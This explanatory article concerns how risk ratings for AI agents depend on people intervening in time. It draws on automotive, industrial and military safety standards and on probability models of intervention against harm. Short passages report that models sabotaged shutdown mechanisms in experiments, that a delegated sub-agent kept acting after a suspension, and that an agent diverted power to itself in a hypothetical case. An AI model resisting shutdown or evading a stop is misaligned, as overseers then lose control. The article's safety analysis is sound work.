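# Rating the Risk of AI Agents When Human Operators Can No Longer Intervene

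## What controllability is and why a risk rating depends on it

In safety engineering, controllability is a person's ability to avoid or limit harm by reacting in time when something goes wrong. Engineers have long considered it when rating the risk of cars, machines and weapons, because a steering fault that an alert driver can correct is less dangerous than the same fault in a vehicle that nobody can steer. The same consideration now applies to AI agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal, using software tools or machinery, without a human instruction for each step. "AI agent" has no standard definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026) note in *Defining AI Agents* that OpenAI stresses completing tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses that a language model directs its own process and use of tools. Under either definition, an agent acts between human instructions,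 so its errors can do damage before anyone sees them.

### Intervention time and time to harm

Suppose an agent that pays a company's suppliers reads a forged email about changed bank details and starts sending payments to the wrong account. Stopping it takes five steps, in order. Someone has to notice the payments, perhaps because an alert fires. They have to understand what is happening, since an odd batch of payments may be legitimate. They have to decide what to do, which can mean weighing late fees against possible fraud, or finding the colleague with the authority to halt payments. They have to act. Finally, the action has to take effect, because payments continue if a cancellation waits for the next batch run. The intervention time runs from the start of the fault until the action takes effect.

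The other quantity is the time to harm: the time from the start of the fault until nobody can prevent the damage any longer. A person has control only if

*noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + taking effect < time to harm.*

*How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an October 2026 opinion article in Eurasia Review, proposes much the same test for military systems and adds that operators must confirm that the intervention worked.

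An example with invented numbers shows why the comparison matters. Suppose the agent sends one wrong payment of €5,000 every minute, and the bank holds each payment for 10 minutes before releasing it, after which the money can't be recovered. The accounts clerk takes 3 minutes to notice the problem, 2 minutes to understand it, 45 seconds to decide what to do and 30 seconds to act, and the cancellation takes effect 15 seconds later, for a total of 6.5 minutes. By then the bank is holding seven wrong payments, all of which the clerk cancels, so the company loses nothing. If the company cuts the hold to zero because its suppliers want their money faster, the same seven payments leave the bank before the clerk can cancel them. The company then loses €35,000, although the clerk is as quick as before and the agent is no more prone to error.

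Whether the clerk can intervene in time depends on which harm is being rated. Without the hold, she cannot prevent the first loss of €5,000, but the agent would take about 100 minutes to lose €500,000, so she has plenty of time to prevent that. Intervention times also vary. If she is at lunch and takes 8 minutes to notice, the total comes to 11.5 minutes and two payments go out even with the hold in place. Similarly, the Eurasia Review article points out that in testing, an average response time can hide the occasional delay that misses a critical deadline. It therefore makes sense to treat controllability as the probability that a person intervenes in time.

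That probability is what enters a risk rating. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. Functional safety is the engineering discipline that keeps risk from malfunctioning electronic and software systems acceptably low, and timely intervention helps by making it less likely that a fault ends in harm. In rough form,

*expected harm per year = f × (1 − c) × H,*

where *f* is the number of faults per year, *c* the probability that a person intervenes in time, and *H* the harm from a fault that nobody catches in time. If the payments agent goes wrong twice a year, removing the hold takes *c* from 1 to 0 and the expected loss from nothing to €70,000. Someone who looked only at the agent's error rate and the size of its payments would have given it the same rating before and after. The formula also puts a limit on what the loss of control can do. With *c* at zero the risk is whatever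 *f* and *H* make it, and for an agent that only formats documents this may be very little.

AI standards also use the word in a wider sense. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification, treats controllability as the property that lets a controller intervene in an AI system's functioning. The system must be able to represent its state to the controller, so that the controller can notice and understand what is happening, and to accept and execute instructions, so that the controller's action takes effect. Neither condition sets a deadline. The specification's introduction says only that a handover of control should ideally fit within reasonable limits of time. The controller may also be another machine. The payments agent without a hold could therefore meet both conditions and still be beyond the clerk's control. A risk rating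 needs the car industry's narrower sense. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, controllability means that the driver can avoid a specified harm through "timely reactions". *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes four classes of controllability, from C0 (easiest to control) to C3 (hardest).

How much time people have to intervene depends largely on their role in the agent's actions. People are *in the loop* when they approve each action, *on the loop* when they watch and can stop actions, and *out of the loop* when they cannot affect individual actions. A clerk in the loop can spend an hour checking a payment because no money moves until she approves it. If she is on the loop, the payment goes ahead unless she stops it in time. The requirements listed in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) reflect this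 difference. Both arrangements need a human operator to be present, but on-the-loop control also needs a manual override that the operator can use at any time. People out of the loop may have set limits beforehand, such as a cap on daily transfers, but they cannot change which payment goes out next. Staff who watch a process that finishes faster than anyone can react are out of the loop, even if their company believes they are on it.

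### Reversibility, stop buttons and willingness

Reversibility is whether, and how easily, someone can undo an action after it has taken effect. It often goes together with controllability, but either can exist without the other. An agent may delete a folder too quickly for anyone to react, but the folder can still be restored from a backup. An email held for a minute before it goes out is easy to stop during that minute but can't be unsent afterwards. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, lists pushed code, published files and sent messages as examples of actions that no control on the user's own machine can reverse, and concludes that such actions need approval beforehand rather than monitoring. Stopping an agent also does not repair what it has already done. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) imagines an agent that diverts electricity to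 its own computation and takes down a country's desalination plants. The plants stay down after the agent is halted, and capacity returns only over days.

A stop button covers only one of the five steps in the chain, acting, and it helps only if the other four work. Perez's plainest example doesn't involve AI. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, with a marked stop button beside them, before a transit employee stopped the machine. He died ten days later. Pressing the button needed no permission, so the failure was in the step from noticing to acting. Trained professionals also leave stops unused. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation project in which pilots broke off only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to do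 so.

With an AI agent, the last step can also fail. In a hypothetical case in the Eurasia Review article, an operator suspends a logistics system's authority to redirect shipments. The main interface acknowledges the order, but a second agent, to which the system had delegated work, keeps issuing changes through a separate service. European law treats stopping the system as one of several capabilities. As the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* summarises Article 14(4) of the EU AI Act, the human overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), interpret the output correctly, override it, and interrupt the system. Perez objects that the Act does not specify who may order a halt or on what evidence. These gaps can easily delay the decision to stop by more time than the stop button saves.

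The agent's willingness to be stopped is a separate matter, and the one that gets the most attention in AI safety research. Perez reviews the experiments on this. Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, including GPT-5, and some of the models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. These trials used artificial dilemmas, while in a benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios, the rate of misaligned behaviour connected with resisting shutdown was about 16%, among the lowest of the motives tested. Agents can also obey too readily. One shut itself down and deleted its files at the request of a stranger who had copied its owner's display name.

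An unwilling agent can destroy controllability by hiding a fault, so that people take longer to notice it, or by disabling the switch, so that the stop has no effect. But even a fully obedient payments agent acts too fast for the clerk to stop it if there is no hold on payments. An agent that resists may also remain controllable, because a model's output becomes an action only through the program that runs it. Perez points out that someone can revoke that program's credentials or cut its connection whatever the model produces. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) cites a similar distinction by Bengio between active loss of control, in which the AI system undermines human control, and passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. A company that removes a payment hold for speed is much closer to the passive kind.

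### From a brief pause to a change of rules

People can intervene in a running system in many ways short of shutting it down. Herrmann (2025), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, sorts these interventions into six levels by the mental effort they require. All of them are temporary, and the system returns to its normal behaviour after a set time or once the case is closed.

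At level 1, a person only pauses the system, as when a driver interrupts automatic parking until a group of children has passed. At level 2, the person takes over, for example by steering through a construction site or correcting a single decision by hand. At level 3, the person changes the data, thresholds or rules behind the current process, for example so that a warehouse system no longer gives certain goods priority. At level 4, the person makes the same kinds of changes as an experiment, as when a plant operator raises an alarm threshold to see whether a machine really was about to fail. At level 5, the person changes how the system handles future cases, for example by holding back a type of order until a supplier has updated its warranties. At level 6, the person changes several processes that affect one another, for example by postponing the use of high-energy appliances in a smart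 home until the sun is out.

Herrmann attributes the rising effort to planning. A pause requires only watching and deciding when to resume. Taking over can draw on routine, the way an experienced driver steers without thinking. Changing a threshold requires predicting what the new value will do, and an experiment requires revising the plan as results come in. When the effects lie in the future, feedback comes too late to correct a poor guess, and when processes are linked, the person must also foresee side effects. Herrmann derived this order from a psychological theory of how people regulate their actions and did not test it. The order seems plausible, and it matters because planning takes up part of the intervention time, so a fast-moving fault probably leaves time for little besides a pause.

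The pause also has an advantage over the emergency stop, after which restarting can be slow and expensive. Herrmann argues that people therefore avoid the stop button and let a doubtful process run on. Some lorry drivers switch off their brake assistant near motorway entries, where it brakes unnecessarily, and then forget to switch it on again. With a button that suspended the assistant for a fixed period, they wouldn't have to remember. An intervention that causes little disruption and ends by itself should be easier to decide on, which would shorten the time spent deciding, something a faster alarm or better switch can't do.

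### The user's role

Which of these interventions a person can make depends on the role the agent's developers have left for them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and distinguishes five levels by the user's role. Later scoring schemes for agents use these roles. The paper's example systems date from June 2025.

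| Level and user's role | Division of work | Controls the user must have | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | Planning; invoking or approving each action | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2, collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks | Taking over and handing back at any point; a shared view of progress | OpenAI Operator |
| 3, consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | Detailed feedback, beyond simple approval | Gemini Deep Research |
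| 4, approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or the action is consequential | Approving such actions; setting conditions for when it must ask | Devin |
| 5, observer | The agent plans and does everything; the user can read its logs | An emergency off-switch | Voyager |

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy level is a design decision, separate from its capability. An agent that must consult its user before every step has low autonomy even if it is very capable, while a simple agent that runs calculations unsupervised in the background has high autonomy. The simple agent may well be safer, so an autonomy level alone is not a risk rating.

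A level also doesn't guarantee control, because the levels record which controls exist but not how fast a person can use them. An approver who clicks through dozens of requests an hour is formally in the loop but may catch nothing, a danger that Feng and colleagues call rubber stamping. An observer with an off-switch is on the loop if the harm builds up over hours, but out of the loop if it takes a second. Their "user" can also be another AI agent, so even level 1 may involve no person. Rating an agent's risk therefore requires knowing how well anyone can measure controllability and what happens to the risk when controllability falls to zero.

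## How safety standards count human intervention

ISO 26262, a standard that dates from 2011 and covers faults in a vehicle's electronics and software, gives car engineers a set procedure for including a driver's ability to intervene in a risk rating. It was designed for conventional cars, with a person at the wheel and systems such as airbags, stability control and emergency brake assist.

### From a fault to a rating

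*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) describes three steps. Engineers first list the ways a function could malfunction, by brainstorming or from records of earlier faults. They then consider each malfunction in different driving situations. A malfunction in a situation where it could hurt someone is a *hazardous event*, so a single steering fault can produce several, for example one on the motorway and another in a car park. Finally, the engineers assign each hazardous event a class for severity, exposure and controllability. Exposure is how often the driving situation arises, regardless of how often the fault occurs. For controllability, they assume an average driver in suitable condition and with standard training.

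Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, gives the wording of the classes between the extremes:

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Almost never | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
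| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
| 4 | – | High probability | – |

The three classes together determine the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, which runs from A to D, with D the most demanding. The rule is a simple sum:

*S + E + C = 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives ASIL C, 8 gives ASIL B, and 7 gives ASIL A.*

A sum of 6 or less gets no ASIL, and neither does any event with a zero in one of the three classes. These events fall under "quality management", which means that the manufacturer's ordinary engineering practice is enough. (The C in "ASIL C" is only a letter in the ranking and has nothing to do with controllability.)

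Suppose a fault makes a car pull to one side at motorway speed, and engineers rate it S3 and E4, the worst class on both scales. If the pull is weak enough for drivers to steer against it easily (C1), the class numbers add up to 8 and the event gets ASIL B. A stronger pull that drivers can normally still control (C2) gets ASIL C, and one that wrenches the wheel out of their hands (C3) gets ASIL D. A milder event, such as a loss of engine power while overtaking, might be rated S2 and E3. It would then get no ASIL at C1, ASIL A at C2 and ASIL B at C3.

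Controllability also decides whether many events need special treatment. Excluding the zero classes, severity and exposure can combine in twelve ways. In the table that Lohn reproduces, three of these combinations get an ASIL at C1, six at C2 and nine at C3. An event that drivers can easily control (C1) never gets more than ASIL B, even if it could kill someone and the situation arises very often. In Lohn's examples, an airbag that deploys when it shouldn't gets ASIL D, as do some self-steering failures, while a brake light failure gets ASIL B and a failure of the rear lights on both sides gets ASIL A.

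### What an ASIL measures

*Conceptualising Automated Driving Shared Control Hazard Causes* (Monkhouse, 2022) distinguishes two meanings of Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). While engineers are developing the concept of a function, the ASIL indicates how risky a hazardous event is, and during design it indicates how rigorously they have to work. The rating passes from the hazardous event to a safety goal, such as preventing the car from steering by itself, and then to the hardware and software requirements that serve the goal. A requirement that serves several goals takes the highest ASIL among them.

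An ASIL therefore doesn't measure the risk that remains in the finished car. If the development work succeeds, a steering system with ASIL D may well be less likely to hurt anyone than a rear light with ASIL A. A reader can't calculate the remaining risk from the standard either. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Risk Management Core* that ISO 26262 contains no explicit criteria for acceptable risk and doesn't quantify how far its measures reduce risk. Manufacturers follow the measures for the relevant level, and the industry accepts the result as reasonable.

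The levels are also only a ranking, so a rise of two levels does not correspond to any fixed multiple of risk. Schildbach lists hardware targets of at most 100 random faults per billion hours of operation for ASIL B and ASIL C, and at most 10 for ASIL D. When the motorway steering fault moves from C1 to C2, its level rises from ASIL B to ASIL C but the target stays the same. The move from C2 to C3 raises it to ASIL D and cuts the target to a tenth. A manufacturer can instead argue that a component has proved itself in use, in which case the permissible incident rates per billion hours are 100 for ASIL B, 10 for ASIL C and 1 for ASIL D, so the same two moves cut the permissible rate to a hundredth. In the formula for expected harm, *f* × (1 − *c*) × *H*, a lower probability of timely intervention *c* requires a lower fault rate *f* to keep the risk the same. ISO 26262 follows that logic but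 has no single figure for how much lower *f* must be.

The top of the controllability scale is a bigger problem for rating AI agents, because C3 covers both faults that are difficult to control and faults that are impossible to control. A steering fault that a few skilled drivers could still correct can get the same ASIL as the same fault in a car with nobody at the wheel. Removing the remaining human control from a function already rated C3 therefore raises the risk without changing the rating.

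### Where the idea came from

Monkhouse traces controllability in car safety to DRIVE, a set of European research projects in the early 1990s. The DRIVE researchers treated it as the probability that links a hazardous event to an accident, and divided it into five levels. These ranged from events that were only a nuisance, with no chance of becoming an accident, to uncontrollable events, whose outcome nobody could improve by intervening. Another project, CAST, used a vehicle simulator to test the assumption that accidents become more likely as controllability falls. For the hazards it simulated, the results correlated with ratings that analysts had made at their desks beforehand. This is some evidence that experts can rank faults by controllability, at least for cars with a human driver.

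Meanwhile, carmakers were using software to control more and more of the engine, and the British government set up the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association (MISRA) to advise them on doing so safely. *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety* (Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid, 2020) describes the risk model in MISRA's guidelines. That model already defined controllability much as ISO 26262 does today. It combined controllability with the likelihood of the event and the severity of the resulting accident, whereas the DRIVE scale appeared to tie controllability directly to the required level of safety integrity.

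Engineers wanted the extra factor because an analyst can imagine a fatal outcome for almost any fault in a car, even a trivial one. Rating faults by their worst outcome would put nearly all of them at the top of the scale. Asking how likely the driver is to cope with a fault separates the trivial ones from the dangerous ones.

A similar idea appeared earlier in aviation. In the late 1960s, test pilots and engineers began using the Cooper-Harper scale to rate how well an aircraft handles. The failure categories in DO-178C, a standard for airborne software, also take account of the flight crew's ability to cope with a failure.

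### The driver behind the rating

In practice, engineers usually assign the controllability class by expert judgement, combining what they know about the function with their experience of how vehicles handle. Monkhouse accepts that this can look unscientific but considers it workable, because vehicles have changed slowly and drivers have used much the same controls for a century. This argument is much weaker for AI agents. They have no comparable history, and the people who supervise them do not share a standard set of controls or have to pass a common test, as drivers do.

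Engineers can also work backwards from what a driver can handle to a limit on the fault. Monkhouse gives the example of a monitor that compares how hard the driver presses the accelerator with how hard the engine is pushing. A possible target is that acceleration must not exceed the driver's demand by more than 1.5 metres per second squared for longer than one second. A fault at that limit makes the car about 5 km/h faster than the driver intended before the monitor acts, and the driver can deal with that by braking. For cars with a separate motor in each wheel, engineers used studies of drivers' responses to derive a limit of 30 kilowatts per tonne on the difference in power between a pair of wheels.

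This approach may transfer to AI agents better than the classes do, because nobody has to estimate how often the agent will fail. Suppose the clerk who watches a payments agent normally needs 6.5 minutes to stop it, and the company can bear a loss of €10,000. If software outside the agent prevents it from sending more than €10,000 in any ten minutes, the clerk will normally stop it before the loss exceeds that sum, however badly the agent goes wrong. The limit still depends on a realistic estimate of how quickly the clerk responds.

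For cars, that estimate assumes that drivers are always in control of the vehicle, as the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires, and that they always know what is going on around them because they are constantly steering and braking. Engineers have also generally assumed that a faulty function can simply switch itself off. If stability control fails, a warning lamp comes on and the driver continues without the system. The driver is therefore the fallback for most of the electronics in the car.

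Automation weakens all of these assumptions. Monkhouse and colleagues cite human factors research suggesting that automation can make drivers worse at spotting hazards, reacting to them and taking back control. Schildbach expects the controllability class to generally rise to C3 at automation level 3 and above, where the driver no longer has to watch the road constantly. The two worked examples would then get ASIL D and ASIL B, whatever their rating in a conventional car. Switching off is also no longer a safe response, because an automated car without a driver to take over has to keep steering.

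Salem and colleagues also point out that human drivers' abilities served as a reference for acceptable risk as long as a driver could overrule an assistance system. Without that driver, manufacturers need a new way to estimate the risk and a new standard for how much of it to accept.

Level 2 may be the most misleading case. The car steers and controls its speed, while the driver is supposed to watch and stay ready to intervene. Because the driver is formally responsible, raters can still lower the risk rating on the assumption that the driver is attentive. If attention declines gradually as the automation improves, timely intervention becomes less likely, but the rating need not change until the car reaches level 3. A clerk who is supposed to watch hundreds of automated payments a day is in much the same position.

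Lohn notes that a driver's ability to take over also lets engineers use AI components that would otherwise fall far short of the required reliability, because high controllability keeps the ASIL low. Without a driver, the components may have to be extremely reliable. Lohn calculates that a system classifying ten images per second, where any misclassification could cause a failure, would need an accuracy of 99.999997% to keep failures down to one in a thousand hours. The least demanding automotive level corresponds to about one failure in a million hours. An agent that takes one action per minute would reach that rate only if no more than one action in 60 million were dangerous, which ordinary testing before deployment could not establish.

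### Failure rates and control categories

ISO 26262 is the car industry's adaptation of IEC 61508, a general standard for functional safety. According to Salem and colleagues, IEC 61508 separates how much a safety function must reduce risk from its integrity (the probability that it works when required), while ISO 26262 combines the two in the ASIL. IEC 61508 also counts damage to property and the environment as harm, whereas ISO 26262 counts only injury and damage to health.

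The integrity levels (SILs) in IEC 61508 run from 1 to 4 and correspond to failure rates. For safety functions that act only occasionally, Lohn gives approximate rates of one failure in 10 uses at SIL 1, one in 100 at SIL 2, one in 1,000 at SIL 3 and one in 10,000 at SIL 4.

Suppose an AI agent runs a chemical reactor and lets it overheat once a year on average, and the company will accept one rupture in 1,000 years. An automatic cut-off valve can then fail at most once in 1,000 uses, which is roughly SIL 3. If an operator notices and corrects nine out of ten overheatings before the valve has to act, the valve can fail once in 100 uses, roughly SIL 2, and the company still meets its target. If the company later removes the operator, the valve has to become ten times as reliable.

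The calculation assigns a specific number to the operator's contribution, which an ASIL doesn't. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the operator catches nine out of ten overheatings. If the operator catches only half, the expected rate of ruptures with the SIL 2 valve rises from one in 1,000 years to one in 200 years. The operator and the valve must also fail independently. If the same temperature sensor feeds both the operator's screen and the valve, a broken sensor would defeat them together, and the multiplication would no longer be valid.

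Weapons engineers in the United States take a different approach and avoid estimating how often software fails. They use *MIL-STD-882E*, the Department of Defense's standard for system safety. According to the passage that Lohn quotes, the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be based on historical data. The US military therefore assumes in a fault analysis that the software will fail, with a probability of 1, unless there is evidence for a lower figure. Analysts then have to consider how much damage the failure would do and whether anything could stop it.

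The standard divides software into five control categories: autonomous, semi-autonomous, redundant fault tolerant, influential and no safety impact. Software counts as autonomous if it controls hardware that could affect safety and no "predetermined safe detection and intervention" could prevent an accident. The category includes time-critical functions. An earlier version, MIL-STD-882C, had a similar scale. Monkhouse describes it as running from software with full control and no possibility of intervention, through displays that require an operator to act immediately, to software with no safety-critical control function.

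According to LDRA, which sells software testing tools, developers combine the five control categories with four severity categories in a matrix. Each cell assigns a criticality index, which sets the minimum safety tasks the developers must carry out. The severity descriptions include financial losses in dollars, so damage that injures nobody can also count. The latest edition appears to be the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1*, dated 27 September 2023. A US military working group has since taken on the task of recommending whether to revise the standard, cancel it in favour of a civilian one, or replace parts of it with references to civilian standards.

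A control category is easier to assign to an AI agent than a controllability class. Analysts check whether the design includes a way to detect a fault and intervene, and they don't have to estimate how an average person would perform. The category also reflects the loss of intervention, which is the change that matters most here. If a company removes the only check on an agent that operates a crane, the agent moves into the autonomous category, even if its software and error rate stay the same. But a category based on the design gives little information about whether the intervention succeeds. A supervisor who has a working stop switch but looks at the screen once an hour counts the same as one who never looks away. The intervening "control entity" can also be a machine, so a lower category does not guarantee that a person is involved.

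### Standards for AI systems

Standards bodies have begun to adapt functional safety to AI. The main published document is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. As a technical report, it offers methods and examples but sets no requirements.

An example classification scheme in ISO/IEC (2024) sorts AI systems along two scales. One scale concerns the technology. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review with existing safety standards. Class II covers AI for which those standards are not enough, but additional methods can fill the gap. Class III covers AI for which nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods. Deep learning models are more likely to be in class II or III, so the large language models behind today's AI agents probably belong there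 too. The other scale concerns how the system uses the AI. The AI agent examples in the right-hand column do not come from ISO/IEC.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, with automated decisions possible | An agent that decides when to shut down a reactor |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automated decisions | An agent that diagnoses faulty sensors for an operator |
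| B1, B2 | Used only to develop a safety-related system; the same distinction applies | A coding agent that helps to write the shutdown software |
| C | Outside the safety function but with an indirect effect on it | An agent that runs the reactor next to a conventional cut-off |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | An agent that writes reports on an isolated computer |

This scheme accounts for human involvement mainly in the difference between A1 and A2, where putting a person in charge of the decision moves the system down a level. But even then, ISO/IEC know of no adequate methods for class III at any level from A1 to C. Existing safety concepts are enough only at level D, because a strict separation there prevents the AI from affecting the safety function.

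Level C is probably the most relevant to agents in industry. The reactor agent determines how often the cut-off has to work, although it is not part of the cut-off. An agent that overheats the reactor every week instead of every year makes about fifty times as many demands on the same valve. Installing a worse agent therefore makes the plant more dangerous, even if the valve is conventional.

ISO/IEC treat the level of automation as a risk factor in its own right, since it determines how much the operator knows about the system and what the operator can do. One remedy they discuss is a supervisor that approves the AI's decisions or steps in when the situation becomes critical. The supervisor can be a technical system or a person, perhaps with a simulator that shows the likely results of different decisions. But they warn that human oversight sometimes fails to reduce the risk enough and can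 even add to it. In their example, an automated car drives slowly because it has detected black ice. The driver hasn't noticed the ice, doesn't understand why the car is going slowly, and takes over.

The formula for expected harm counts the faults that people catch, but not the harm they cause by overruling a system that was right. A fuller estimate would subtract the harm they cause from the harm they prevent. If an agent is already more reliable than the people who overrule it, removing them could lower the risk, even though controllability falls. The classification scheme doesn't help a company decide when an agent has reached that point, because it has no classes for how likely a person is to intervene in time or to do so correctly.

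A more demanding series of specifications, TS 22440, is in development under the same title as the technical report. BSI, the British standards body, describes it as joint work by ISO/IEC's committee on AI and the IEC's committee on functional safety. According to BSI, one reason for the proposal is that existing general functional safety standards do not cover AI comprehensively. Part 1 will contain requirements, which engineers should use together with the applicable functional safety standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project entry. Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* will contain worked examples. It was a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026, and the series still appears unfinished. For road vehicles, ISO (2024) has published a separate specification, PAS 8800, with a clause on applying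 ISO 26262 to AI systems.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The Claude Code handbook's summary of the article's fourth paragraph lists five abilities that the overseer must have, such as being able to interrupt the system, but gives no deadline or success rate for any of them. On that summary, a clerk who can interrupt the payments agent within ten seconds and one who can do so within ten minutes both have the ability that the Act requires. If the agent sends €5,000 a minute and the bank releases the money at once, the first clerk limits the loss to about one payment, while the second allows a loss of around €50,000.

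No standard appears to assign a trading agent or a clinical agent a level that depends on whether people can intervene in time. The car industry's method could in principle serve as a model for clinical agents, since their errors can injure people. This would first require defining a clinical counterpart to the average driver, including how many patients that person watches at once, and specifying how long each kind of error takes to do harm. The method fits trading less well, because a fault that only loses money would get no ASIL, however large the loss or short the time to stop it.

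## Models of risk when the operator is removed

Controllability classes and control categories are discrete. A mathematical model can instead treat the probability of timely intervention, *c*, as continuous and derive it from how long people take to intervene and how long a fault takes to do harm.

### A race between intervention and harm

One model assumes that, in every second after a fault starts, there is a small fixed chance that a person's intervention takes effect and a different fixed chance that the harm becomes unavoidable. Whichever happens first decides the outcome. The waiting time for each event has an exponential distribution, whose only parameter is its rate, or one divided by the mean. If people take 5 minutes on average to intervene, the intervention rate μ is 0.2 per minute. If harm becomes unavoidable after 1 minute on average, the harm rate λ is 1 per minute.

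For the intervention to win, it has to take effect at some time *t* before the harm has occurred. Interventions have a probability density of μ·exp(−μt) at time *t*, and the chance that there has been no harm by then is exp(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up over all times from zero onwards gives

*c = ∫ μ·exp(−μt)·exp(−λt) dt = μ / (μ + λ).*

With the rates above, *c* is 0.2 / 1.2, or one in six. The same formula gives these results for a person who needs 5 minutes on average:

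| Mean time to harm | Chance that the person intervenes in time |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 10 minutes | 67% |
| 5 minutes | 50% |
| 1 minute | 17% |
| 1 second | 0.3% |

The model also shows how much risk a company adds by removing the operator. Expected harm is proportional to 1 − *c*, so setting *c* to zero multiplies it by 1 / (1 − *c*), which simplifies to

*1 + (mean time to harm ÷ mean intervention time).*

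Removing the operator makes expected harm 13 times as high if a fault takes an hour on average to cause harm, but only 1.2 times as high if it takes a minute, because the operator was already too slow to stop most faults in time. A company therefore increases risk by the largest factor when it removes people from slow processes, where they were preventing the largest share of harm.

### Where the exponential assumption goes wrong

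An exponential waiting time gives the person in the example an 18% chance of stopping the fault within the first minute, although the average is five. That is hard to believe of someone who has to notice the fault, understand it, decide what to do, act, and then wait for the action to take effect. Suppose instead that each of these five steps takes an exponentially distributed time averaging 1 minute. The total still averages 5 minutes, but the person now has to complete all five steps before the harm occurs. The harm also takes 1 minute on average, so each step has a 50% chance of finishing first if the harm has not yet occurred, and *c* falls from 1/6 to 1/32. If the harm always arrives after exactly one minute, *c* is only about 0.4%.

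When people have enough time, the race formula can be too pessimistic. For example, the clerk needs 6.5 minutes on average to stop a payments agent, and her bank holds every payment for 10 minutes. The formula gives her a 61% chance of saving a payment. But the hold is fixed, and the variation in her five steps partly averages out. If the steps are equal, her chance is 88%. In both examples, the formula assumes that response times and deadlines vary more than they do. This pulls *c* towards the middle, making the formula too optimistic about fast faults and too pessimistic about slow ones.

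The exponential distribution also underestimates how often long delays occur. It implies that an intervention takes more than ten times the average only once in about 22,000 faults, but clerks are away from their desks, at lunch for example, far more often than that. If nobody is watching for a tenth of the day, *c* can't rise much above 90% for any harm that takes less time than the absence, no matter how quickly the clerk responds when she is at her desk.

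The formula also treats the two times as independent, but a single fault can easily affect both. An agent that starts sending hundreds of wrong payments shortens the time to a serious loss, and it may also send the clerk so many alerts that she takes longer to understand the problem. She may also act in time but do the wrong thing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a method for estimating operator error that combines the probability of running out of time with the probability of failing at the task. If a person has a one in six chance of acting in time and then does the right thing nine times out of ten, *c* is 15% rather than 17%.

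Nuclear engineers have studied this problem for some time. *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024) describes a workshop on estimating the probability that operators need more time for a task than they have. The analysis assigns probability distributions to both the time required and the time available. According to *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024), analysts get the time required from walkthroughs, training records and interviews with experienced operators, then typically reduce it to a single figure, such as the mean or the 95th percentile. A single figure can hide the risk from slow crews and unusual plant conditions. A company could collect similar data on an AI agent by injecting harmless faults at random times and recording how long its staff take to stop them. It would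 then not need to assume an exponential distribution.

### Agents that keep trying

Some harm depends on how many times an agent tries something rather than on how many minutes pass. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, models an agent that makes one attempt after another at a task. Each attempt can end the run in one of four ways: the agent completes the task as authorised (with probability *s*), it stops safely or hands over to a person (*g*), it does something outside its permitted scope (*e*), or an external monitor halts it (*d*). Otherwise it tries again. If these probabilities stay constant and the agent has unlimited attempts, the chance that the run ends with an out-of-scope action is

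*e / (s + g + e + d).*

This model is the race formula with more possible outcomes. The monitor can be a person, in which case removing the operator sets *d* to zero. This raises the risk most when nothing else would end the run before the agent goes out of scope. With invented values of 5% for *s* (finishing the task), 2% for *g* (giving up), 1% for *e* (going out of scope) and 2% for *d* (being stopped by the monitor), 10% of runs end out of scope with the operator and 12.5% without. If the agent cannot complete the task within its permissions, *s* is zero, and the risk is 20% with the operator and 33% without. If the agent also never gives up, the risk is 33% with the operator and 100% without.

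A limit on the number of attempts can do part of the operator's job. With at most *K* attempts, and *h* for the sum of the four probabilities, the risk becomes

*(e / h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K].*

For the impossible task and an agent that sometimes gives up, a limit of five attempts reduces the risk to 4.5% with the operator and 4.7% without. The operator makes little difference because five attempts rarely leave them enough time to step in. Bouke warns that such a calculation does not apply to a different limit if the agent's behaviour depends on how many attempts it has left. If twenty agents work independently under the same limit, the chance that at least one acts out of scope is about 60%, with or without an operator for each. If their behaviour is correlated because they share a model or an environment, the chance for twenty unsupervised agents could be anywhere from 4.7% to 94%.

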